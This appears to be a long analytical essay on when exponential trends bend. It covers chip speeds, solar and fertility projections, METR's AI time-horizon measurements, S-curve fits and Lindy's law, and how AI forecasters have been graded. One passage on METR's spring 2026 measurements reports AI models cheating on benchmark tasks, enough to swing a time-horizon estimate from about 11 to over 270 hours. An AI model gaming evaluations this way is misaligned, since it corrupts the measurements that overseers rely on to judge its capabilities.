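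An extrapolation can fail even when one for a closely related trend succeeds. In 1996 Andrew Grove, then Intel's chief executive, predicted that a processor in 2011 would have a billion transistors and run at 10 gigahertz. Intel's main desktop chips of 2011 did have about a billion transistors, but they ran at less than 4 gigahertz. Grove's clock speed forecast was too high even though it implied slower growth than a doubling every two years, which would have given more than 30 gigahertz.

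### Slowdowns that didn't arrive

Forecasts of solar power erred in the opposite direction, by underestimating growth. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes scenarios for each source of power in its annual *World Energy Outlook*. The Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra plotted successive editions against what happened. In edition after edition, the scenarios showed the amount of solar capacity added each year levelling off almost at once, but actual additions kept climbing. The agency was in effect projecting total capacity as a straight line from the latest data point, when it was growing exponentially.

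In 2009 the world had 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, and the International Energy Agency's outlook projected 244 by 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016, as *The Economist* recounted in 2024. The agency's projection implied growth of about 12% a year, but the actual rate through 2016 was about 40%.

The IEA replies that its scenarios are not forecasts. Its central scenario is meant to show where policies already adopted or announced would lead, and governments kept adopting stronger ones. Von Foerster and his colleagues made a similar distinction in their 1962 reply to critics, "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". The distinction is valid, because a projection based on existing policies is not wrong just because a government later passes a new law.

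The defence is less convincing for the whole series. For more than a decade nearly all the errors were too low, whereas some editions would have come out too high if policies had been as likely to weaken as to strengthen. Solar panels were also getting cheaper as factories made more of them, which would have raised demand even under fixed policies. And many readers used the central scenario as a forecast, whatever the agency called it. However, additions did sometimes stall, as in 2018 when China cut its subsidies, so a levelling off would not have looked absurd in any single year.

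Alexander also cites the UN's birth rate projections. In countries where births were falling, UN demographers repeatedly projected that the decline would soon slow or stop, but it continued. South Korea's rate fell to 0.72 children per woman in 2023 before rising slightly, and Alexander notes that Chile's and Colombia's were still falling in 2026.

The error came from where the UN assumed the decline would end. For decades its main projection assumed that fertility in every country would settle at a common level, first at about 2.1 children per woman, which keeps a population stable, and later at 1.85. Since 2010 the UN has used a statistical model fitted to each country's history, but for years this model also assumed that very low rates would recover. The fall in births that made von Foerster's curve fail therefore also went further than professional demographers expected.

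In 1958 the same UN demographers, working from separate assumptions about births and deaths, projected a world population of about 6.3 billion for 2000. That was close to the actual figure of about 6.1 billion, while von Foerster's formula gives 7 billion. A world projection can be good even when its figures for single countries are poor, if the errors partly cancel.

### Tests on dozens of technologies

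People remember these cases because they were spectacular, so we can learn little from them about how often extrapolation fails. To measure that, researchers need a large set of trends chosen before anyone knows how the forecasts turned out. The best tests of this kind use technology costs, which companies and governments have recorded for decades.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues collected the costs and production volumes of 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy sources. They compared six formulas by hindcasting, which means fitting a formula only to the data available at some past date, forecasting the years that followed and comparing the forecast with the record. They repeated this from every possible starting date.

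The two most relevant formulas here are a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, and Wright's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law did best, but Moore's was close behind. Nagy and his colleagues attributed their similar performance to the fact that production also tended to grow exponentially. If cumulative production is x = e^(gt) and cost is proportional to x^(−w), then cost is proportional to e^(−wgt), which is an exponential decline in time. The two laws therefore give the same forecasts as long as production keeps growing at the same rate.

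Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts once production stops growing exponentially. If a factory makes the same number of units every year, each doubling of cumulative production takes longer than the last, so the cost falls more and more slowly under Wright's law but keeps falling at the old rate under Moore's law. Data from decades of exponential growth in production therefore provide little evidence about which law would hold after that growth levelled off, when a forecaster would most need to know.

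The errors grew faster than in proportion to the length of the forecast. Nagy and his colleagues measured them on a logarithmic scale and found that their square root rose linearly with the number of years ahead.

Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, explained this kind of pattern with a simple model and tested it on 53 technologies. Each year, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by a fixed amount μ plus a random shock of typical size K. A forecaster estimates μ as the average change over the past m years and extends it τ years ahead from the latest cost. There are two sources of error. New shocks accumulate, which adds K²τ to the variance (the average squared error). The estimate of μ is also slightly wrong, and that mistake repeats every year, which adds K²τ²/m. Together they give

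variance of the error = K²·(τ + τ²/m)

For short forecasts, the first term dominates, so the typical error grows with the square root of time. Once τ exceeds m, the second term dominates and the error grows almost in proportion to time. Suppose costs vary by about 10% a year around their trend and the forecaster has five years of data. The typical error is then about 12% after one year, a factor of 1.7 after ten years and a factor of 2.7 after twenty. With twenty years of data, the twenty-year error drops to a factor of 1.9.

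Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with thousands of hindcasts, each made from a short stretch of past data. The errors were somewhat larger than independent shocks would produce, because a good or bad year tended to affect the next one. Once they allowed for this and divided each error by the technology's variability, the errors of very different technologies followed nearly the same distribution. If sudden stops had been common among these technologies, the formula would have failed much more often.

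This is good evidence for simple extrapolation, but the sample is biased in its favour. Farmer and Lafond kept only technologies whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount, and people seldom keep long records of unsuccessful products. A cost can also halve repeatedly without reaching zero, whereas speeds and populations run into obstacles that prices do not. The result applies best to a technology that has already improved for years, when the forecast includes a range that widens according to the formula. It does not support extending a trend for twenty years and quoting a single number.

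### Who could have seen the limits

In most of the trends that bent, specialists knew of a limiting mechanism beforehand. Any aeronautical engineer in the 1950s could calculate the heat in a turbojet's intake. Dennard and his colleagues noted in their 1974 paper that transistor leakage failed to shrink with the other properties, thirty years before it stopped clock speeds from rising. Demographers had described since the 1920s how birth rates fell as countries grew richer, and they quickly criticised the doomsday paper. In each case, people could learn of the limit by studying how the growth worked, but not by looking only at the curve.

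Forecasters who expected a slowdown too soon couldn't point to a mechanism that would cause one. In 2009 solar panels made about 0.1% of the world's electricity, so output could double ten times before it matched the total supply, and land and sunlight were not close to running short. Similarly, a population replaces itself at 2.1 children per woman, but nothing was holding the rate there, since couples don't plan their families to keep the population stable.

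Knowing about a limit was often not enough to predict when or how much growth would slow. Demographers correctly predicted that births would fall but misjudged how far. Specialists have also named limits that engineers later overcame. Many in the chip industry once believed that printing circuits with light would not work for widths below about a thousandth of a millimetre, but manufacturers went far below that.

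Economic limits were harder to foresee than physical ones. Alexander thinks a smart economist could have predicted that no country would pay for the next increase in airspeed, but that seems generous. In the 1960s the American, British, French and Soviet governments were all spending heavily on supersonic airliners, and an economist who judged by their budgets would have expected the airspeed record to keep rising.

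## Can the data show when a growth curve will bend?

The specialists who foresaw limits on aircraft and chips had studied engines and transistors. Someone who has only past values can fit an S-curve to them and estimate the ceiling, but the estimate is poor early in the curve, for reasons that follow from the logistic formula.

### How a ceiling appears in the data

Under logistic growth, the percentage growth rate is r(1 − N/K). When N has reached 10% of the ceiling K, growth is only 10% slower than it was at the start. Something that used to double every 7 months now doubles every 7.8. If the series began far below its ceiling, its level falls short by the same fraction:

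N ≈ (exponential value)·(1 − N/K)

When the S-curve reaches a tenth of its ceiling, it is only 10% below the exponential it started on. The quantity in the table doubled every seven months while it was far below its ceiling.

| Share of ceiling reached | Growth rate and level, compared with the exponential | Time from the inflection point |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 46 months before |
| 10% | 90% | 22 months before |
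| 25% | 75% | 11 months before |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 25% | 11 months after |
| 90% | 10% | 22 months after |

Even at the inflection point, the curve is only a factor of two below the exponential. If each measurement can be wrong by that much, noise can hide the bend until it is over. Some real trends give less warning because their growth stops abruptly, as it did for the clock speed of Intel's chips after 2004.

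The same formula also has a consequence that is less comfortable for people who put their faith in a very high ceiling. If T is the early doubling time, the inflection point comes at

t = T·log2(K/N0 − 1)

When the ceiling K is far above the starting value N0, making K a hundred times larger adds log2(100), or about 6.6, doublings before growth bends. At seven months per doubling, that delays the bend by about 46 months. Two people who disagree a hundredfold about the ceiling therefore disagree by less than four years about when growth will start to flatten.

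### How METR measures time horizons

The most active dispute about a possible bend concerns AI time horizons. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The researchers timed people on a set of tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers.

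METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, attempt a task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. A model then attempts each task about six times. For each model, METR fits a curve to the chance of success p on a task that takes a person time t:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·log2(t)

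Here α reflects the model's general ability, and β reflects how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The left side is zero when p is 50%, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β). The horizon measures task difficulty rather than how long the AI works, and AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

METR then plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. In 2025 the line gave a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. When METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. It was 131 days when counting only from 2023, and 89 days when counting only from 2024. Over two years, these three rates imply 13-fold, 48-fold and nearly 300-fold growth, so forecasts depend heavily on the starting year even when people agree that the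 trend is exponential.

The measurements are noisy. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, at 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729. The interval extends roughly a factor of two in each direction, which is as large as the gap between an exponential and an S-curve at its inflection point. Combining measurements from many models reduces the noise, but the models all attempt the same tasks, so an error in the human times for the longest tasks would shift the estimates for all the newest models together. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

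*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. However, a systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The analysis could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which might also change the doubling time.

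By spring 2026, METR had few tasks long enough to test the best models. Only five of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cheating made the estimates even less certain. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR could not settle on a figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, because its estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 if runs with cheating were left out, and more than 270 if cheating counted as success.

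METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. It included much longer tasks, and the exponential trend continued. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgment. METR also asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

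### An S-curve with its bend already past

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the trend might already be bending. They fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025. They noted that METR had also tried an S-curve and found an inflection point far in the future.

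Two S-curves for the same trend can disagree badly because the left side of a logistic looks exponential. Small differences in the data therefore give "wildly different asymptotes", which is METR's reason for not using one. The fit also depends on the scale. METR fits its trend line to the logarithms of the horizons, whereas Ge and his colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizons themselves. In the data of the time, GPT-4's horizon was about 5 minutes and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's was 173. A curve that puts GPT-4 at one minute is wrong by a factor of five, but in squared error those four minutes count the same as an error of about 2% for the newer model. The fitted S-curve therefore depends largely on the last half-dozen models and hardly at all on the growth of earlier years.

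The curve fitted by Ge and colleagues had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, so it typically missed by about 5 minutes rather than 18. They acknowledge that this comparison isn't fair, since METR's curve minimises a different error. They also had too few models to set some aside and test the curve on them.

They offered a second model to explain why growth might have looked exponential until then. It treats a system's ability as a product of two technologies:

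horizon = γ1·base·(1 + γ2·reasoning)

"Base" is what a model can do without working through a problem first. "Reasoning" is the gain from training it to work through problems, a method that began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. Each follows its own S-curve, weighted by γ1 and γ2. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off, unless there is another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning.

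This is Kurzweil's cascade of S-curves, except that growth eventually levels off. To support it, Ge and his colleagues proved a theorem about a product of S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows exponentially at first, more slowly after each inflection point, and hardly at all after the last. Its percentage growth rate only falls, whereas METR's trend sped up around 2024. The fitted model can reproduce that speedup because it switches reasoning on partway through, but the theorem doesn't cover this step, so it supports the fitted model less than it seems to.

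Ge and his colleagues wrote that their goal was "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth" and not to make a rigorous forecast. They called continued exponential growth plausible. *Position*, the version for a machine learning conference, repeats the aim but has a bolder subtitle, "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially". In both versions, they argue that the data don't support exponential growth even in the short term. This claim is stronger than saying that forecasts are fragile, and results from later models could count against it.

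### The models that came next

An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which for the fitted curve was 6 June 2025. OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, released on either side of that date, had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes in the data of the time, so the curve's ceiling must have been between three and four hours.

One model had passed that before the paper came out. METR added Opus 4.5 to its chart on 19 December 2025, at 289 minutes on the old set of tasks, but it wasn't among the 15 models. Since its interval went down to 110 minutes, it couldn't have refuted the curve alone. Metavert lists METR's later figures, all on the enlarged set:

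| Model | Released | Time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 | 3.3–13.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 | 5.3–60.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 | 3.9–11.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 | 3.1–12.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 | 8.5–55.1 |

All five models are above the ceiling, but the comparison needs adjusting because the enlarged task set raised some recent estimates, GPT-5's by 55%. If the ceiling rises by as much, it is at about five or six hours, and three of the five models are close to it. Opus 4.6 is at twice that level, though Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, warned against taking its figure literally because METR had so few long tasks. Only Mythos Preview's whole interval is clearly above the ceiling. A forecaster who follows the best model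 at each date, as both METR and Ge's group did, would say that the S-curve had failed by April, and GPT-6 Astra's estimate of a working week then put this beyond doubt.

The two-part model lasted longer because its predictions matched METR's exponential until July. METR's original trend was at about an hour in early 2025 and implied about five hours by July. In the two-part model, base ability was already levelling off and reasoning was halfway to its ceiling, which left room for roughly one more doubling, to around ten hours. A working week is about four times that. The tasks have changed since, so the exact ratio means little, but no levelling off is visible.

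In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander puts the paper first in a "hall of fame" of slowdowns that people announced too early, ahead of the solar and birth rate projections. This ranking is a little harsh on researchers who said they weren't forecasting. But they did claim that the inflection point had passed, and METR's next few measurements showed that it hadn't.

### Several curves that fit

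The failure of one S-curve doesn't show that growth is exponential. A forum post, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four shapes to METR's results up to GPT-5.2 and found that they described the past almost equally well. The horizon would reach a month in September 2028 with exponential growth and in November 2027 with a growth rate that keeps rising, while the S-curve almost never reached a month. The post also tried a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The data hardly changed the range assumed for that date, so they held almost no information about it.

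A better test is to hide the later data, fit each curve to the rest and compare its predictions with what happened. Epoch AI did this repeatedly in April 2026, mainly with forecasts six months ahead. On METR's horizons and two other measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines on a logarithmic scale, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted the data nearly as well. The test shows that progress sped up, but none of the eight curves had a ceiling, so it didn't measure how well an S-curve would have predicted the data.

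In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated how hard each task was for AI models and compared this with how long it took people. Tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for the models. A model can therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 with a fairly small improvement, but going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger one, even though both are tenfold rises on METR's chart.

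Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth so far. When they plotted estimated ability in place of time horizons, the points nearly matched METR's. But they see no reason why the relation between a task's length and its difficulty must stay the same for longer tasks. If difficulty rose faster with length beyond 30 hours, the time horizon would flatten even while models improved at their old pace. If it rose more slowly, the horizon could keep climbing even as the models' progress slowed. So we couldn't tell from the chart alone whether a bend came from the models or the tasks.

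### Will a trend last as long again?

Alexander thinks the best way to predict a trend's end is to understand what produces it. For people who don't understand it, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it has lasted already. He asks the reader to imagine a geyser that last erupted ten minutes ago. It probably erupts every few minutes or hours, so another eruption within the hour is likely. If it had last erupted 100,000 years ago, an eruption within the hour would be an absurd coincidence.

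The rule follows from one assumption. Suppose a trend will last T years in total and someone looks at it at a random moment, when it is s years old. The fraction s/T is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend will survive past age t if T is greater than t, which is the same as s/T being less than s/t, so

P(T > t) = s/t

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which made it seven years old in 2026. The chance that it lasts beyond nine years is 7/9, so the chance that it ends within two more is 22%. The chance that it lasts another seven is 7/14, or 50%. Seven more years is therefore the median. Alexander says the era should last that long "on average", but the mean of this distribution is infinite. By the same formula, the trend has a 64% chance of lasting another 46 months, the time a hundredfold rise takes at METR's original pace.

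The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott used this reasoning when he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, eight years after it was built. He gave it an even chance of standing for between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it fell after 20. The formula requires the observer to arrive at a random point in the wall's life, which is roughly true of a tourist.

People don't come across growth trends at random, because a trend that ends after a year doesn't get a famous chart. METR published its chart in March 2025, when the growth it described was already six years old. Hardly anyone would have thought to ask in 2020 how much longer that growth would last. If the random moment can only fall after people started watching, the trend's age should be counted from 2025, which shortens its predicted remaining life to a little over a year. Analysts also choose from many possible measures and notice the ones that have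 been unusually smooth. Some of that smoothness is luck, which won't necessarily continue.

The start date is a choice even without this problem. The table applies the formula as of May 2026.

| Where the clock starts | Age of the trend | Chance that it ends within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, when deep learning took over image recognition | 14 years | 13% |
| 2019, Alexander's choice | 7 years | 22% |
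| September 2024, the first reasoning model | 20 months | 55% |
| March 2025, METR's chart | 14 months | 63% |

Alexander's wording arguably favours the third row. He says the expected time until a trend changes shape is the time since it last changed, and Epoch found that the trend changed when reasoning models arrived. A change of shape can also be a speed-up, so even a 55% chance of a change implies a smaller chance of a slowdown.

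The rule is still useful against overconfidence. Anyone who is sure that AI progress will stop this year, or that it will continue until 2040, is claiming to know much more than how long it has lasted so far. But the rule is a weak source of actual probabilities, because reasonable choices move the answer from 13% to 63%.

### Using what people know about the inputs

AI companies know what a data centre costs and how long it takes to build, but they know much less about why larger models keep getting better or how long researchers will keep finding new sources of training data. Even this partial knowledge should count for more than Lindy's law, just as the number of people left to infect counts for more than the age of an epidemic.

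*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's January 2026 update, attributes the recent growth in time horizons, about tenfold a year, partly to a rapid increase in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. If this training starts at 1% of a company's computing and grows tenfold every six months, while total computing triples each year, it would use a third of the total after a year and all of it about four months later. From then on it could grow only as fast as the total. The post therefore predicted slower progress in 2026 or 2027. METR's November update showed no sign of this yet, but the post offers a cause that people can check, which an S-curve fitted to time horizons does not.

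Money sets a similar limit, and even a rough estimate of that limit narrows down when spending would reach it. If spending on AI started at 0.1% of world output and tripled every year, it would reach 3% in 3.1 years and 10% in 4.2. Economists may have no idea which of these shares investors would tolerate, but spending would reach them only about 13 months apart. Time horizons could keep growing even after spending hit its limit, because researchers also find ways to get more from the same computing power. They may find such improvements faster if AI does more of the research.

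## How well have forecasters predicted AI progress?

Since at least 2016, researchers have collected predictions about AI that specify dates, and many can now be checked against what happened. Most forecasters underestimated how fast AI systems would improve on benchmarks, and progress in mathematics surprised them most. Their record on other quantities is mixed.

### Forecasts from before ChatGPT

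In 2016, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, from writing a high school essay to folding laundry. About six years later, Scott Alexander checked their answers in *Through a Glass Darkly*, an article in Asterisk, and concluded that the researchers had judged the overall pace "just right".

Later surveys are less reassuring. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 researchers when unaided machines would outperform people at every task. The median answer was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before. Nobody can check either date yet, but an estimate that moves so far in a year can't have been precise.

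In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament on AI progress from Metaculus, a website that pools many people's forecasts. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined the 69 of 111 questions that had a clear answer by June 2023. Each pooled forecast was a probability distribution, so he found the percentile at which the true value fell. True values would be spread evenly across the percentiles if forecasters were unbiased, but would fall more often at high percentiles if they expected too little progress.

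Across all the questions, Prieto found no overall bias. But benchmark scores tended to exceed the forecasts, while computing power and the number of new papers tended to be lower than forecast. Economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, were slightly below the forecasts, possibly by chance. The computing result is weak evidence about AI because some of the questions concerned a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. The paper counts each covered only about six months and may have depended on conference deadlines.

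*AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports larger errors in a contest that Steinhardt commissioned in August 2021. Professional forecasters on Hypermind predicted what the best scores on four benchmarks would be each June from 2022 to 2025. The best score on MATH, a set of competition math problems, was about 7% at the time, and the forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. The actual score in June 2022 was 50.3%, so almost four years of expected progress had taken less than one year, mainly because of one Google model, Minerva.

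They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from high school to postgraduate level. They predicted a score of 57.1%, and the best model scored 67.5%. Both results fell outside the ranges that the forecasters had considered 90% likely. Performance on a video recognition benchmark was slightly better than forecast. Performance fell short of the forecast only on a benchmark that tests whether models can still recognize images after someone has deliberately tampered with them.

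Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, had been surprised too, and in July 2022 he published his own forecasts for the following June. They did well. The actual MATH score of 69.6% was at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU score was at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better, while Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. People who had just seen Minerva knew that large jumps were possible, and many adjusted their forecasts.

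### Superforecasters and the Mathematical Olympiad

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Superforecasters usually earn the title by predicting geopolitical events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to the AI results that later occurred.

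| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. A single event with a forecast probability of 2.3% doesn't show that the forecast was bad, because such events should happen occasionally. Four unlikely events look worse, since the superforecasters' probabilities multiply to about 1 in 32,000. But multiplying them is valid only for independent events, and these weren't independent, because better language models raised all four results at once. The combined probability could have been as high as 2.3%, so the table is closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

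That mistake came partly from not knowing the field. Steinhardt noted that in their first forecasts for MATH, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the score would pass 55% by 2024. Minerva reached 50% the same summer they made those forecasts. The AI experts gave much higher forecasts from the start, perhaps because they had already heard of Minerva.

Across the 38 questions with known answers, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual members of both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The group's median forecast was more accurate than its members' forecasts, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that simple rules do well on rare events that don't happen and quantities that change slowly, which many of the questions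 concerned. Even so, forecasters who used their own judgment to adjust a trend didn't improve their accuracy on average.

### Unsolved mathematics problems

Forecasters made their largest error on unsolved problems. In a December 2024 survey, published in 2026, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives the median answer as about 2054. In September 2026, 21 months after the survey, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem.

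Other groups' forecasts were closer but still too late. Seventeen forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) gave a median date of December 2035. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Problem by 2040. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the panel, gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027, a forecast he now calls "woefully off".

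In explaining their forecasts for this round, some panelists doubted that AI could be creative enough, while others started from the fact that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems since 2000 (LEAP, 2025). At that pace, the chance of at least one more solution by 2040 is about 45%, so a forecast of 60% implied that AI would raise the pace by only about 50%, even if it had a part in every solution. The base rate accurately described what people had done without AI, but it contained no information about how much AI would add.

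Whether a forecast came true also depends on its wording. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper credits mathematicians and AI models working together. That satisfies the panel's question, which allowed for substantial help. The Metaculus question remains open because it requires an AI to work independently and the result to be published in a peer-reviewed journal.

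### Forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the newsletter AI Digest surveyed 421 people about where AI would be at the end of the year. Most had worked in AI for five years or less, and half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI scored their answers. The starting values for SWE-Bench Verified, FrontierMath and RE-Bench include scores from OpenAI's o3 model, which appeared during the survey.

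| Quantity | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning problems (human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics with checkable answers | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
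| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, and the largest error was on Cybench. Enthusiasts from outside the forecasting elite were more accurate than superforecasters had been, but they forecast only one year ahead and had already seen o3's results. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

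A few respondents forecast a RE-Bench score above 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores for its seven tasks. The survey page included this information, but Epoch suspects that these respondents never considered the limit.

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a step-by-step scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, two of the scenario's writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), compared its predictions for 2025 with events by dividing the actual speed of change in each quantity by the predicted speed. The average was about 65% in February 2026, and about 75% after they added data up to July. At 75%, a change that takes twelve months in the scenario would take sixteen.

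Most of the numbers lagged behind the scenario. It predicted a score of 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation in October 2025, four months later than predicted. Revenue was the exception, since OpenAI was taking in about $20 billion a year when the scenario predicted $18 billion. The graders' overall average for the February data was 65%, which they calculated by averaging within each category first. Averaging all the predictions individually gives 75%.

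Forecasts this aggressive were still more accurate than most. Todd ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) estimated that AI's acceleration of AI research had moved five months ahead of that scenario.

### The expert panel

LEAP has polled more than 300 experts and 60 superforecasters since June 2025, along with members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) reported after the first rounds that the great majority of the panel's forecasts were for far less progress than AI company leaders were predicting.

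The median expert expected AI to score 55% on FrontierMath by 2027 and 75% by 2030, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). By September 2026, the best score was 94%. Todd had expected 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, a more optimistic forecast than most of the panel's.

Forecasters also underestimated progress on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro. Todd's forecast of 23% by the end of 2026 was well above average, but models had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. Three quarters of the superforecasters had expected no more than 60% even by 2030, judging from the figures in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

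The panel has since raised its forecasts, but they may still be too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a round that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Participants predicted the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate that any AI would reach by the end of the year. The longest when the round opened was 1.5 hours. Experts predicted 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. On 8 May, before the round closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

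In the same round, panelists repeated a 2025 exercise, rating how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale of technologies. Superforecasters, who had been more doubtful, moved up by 0.39 points, and experts moved up by 0.20. The superforecasters' median date for AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all desk work was 2047, and the experts' was 2050.

### Company leaders and radiologists

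Public claims are harder to score because nobody agreed on the terms beforehand. In a famous example, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now" and that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks Hinton's prediction as missed. The number of radiologists in the United States rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and there is still a shortage. Those figures refute Hinton's advice, but they don't test his technical claim. Hospitals can need more radiologists even if software reads some scans better than they do, because radiologists also do other work and doctors keep ordering more scans.

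The same website marks three claims about 2025 as missed. In December 2024 Elon Musk wrote on X that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on his blog that AI agents might join the workforce that year and noticeably change what companies produce. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. He didn't say whose code he meant, which makes the claim hard to grade.

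Only one of the five forecasts that the website had settled by September 2026 came true, a prediction of the Olympiad gold medal. However, the site deliberately collects the most attention-grabbing predictions. Todd thinks the company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have predicted well.
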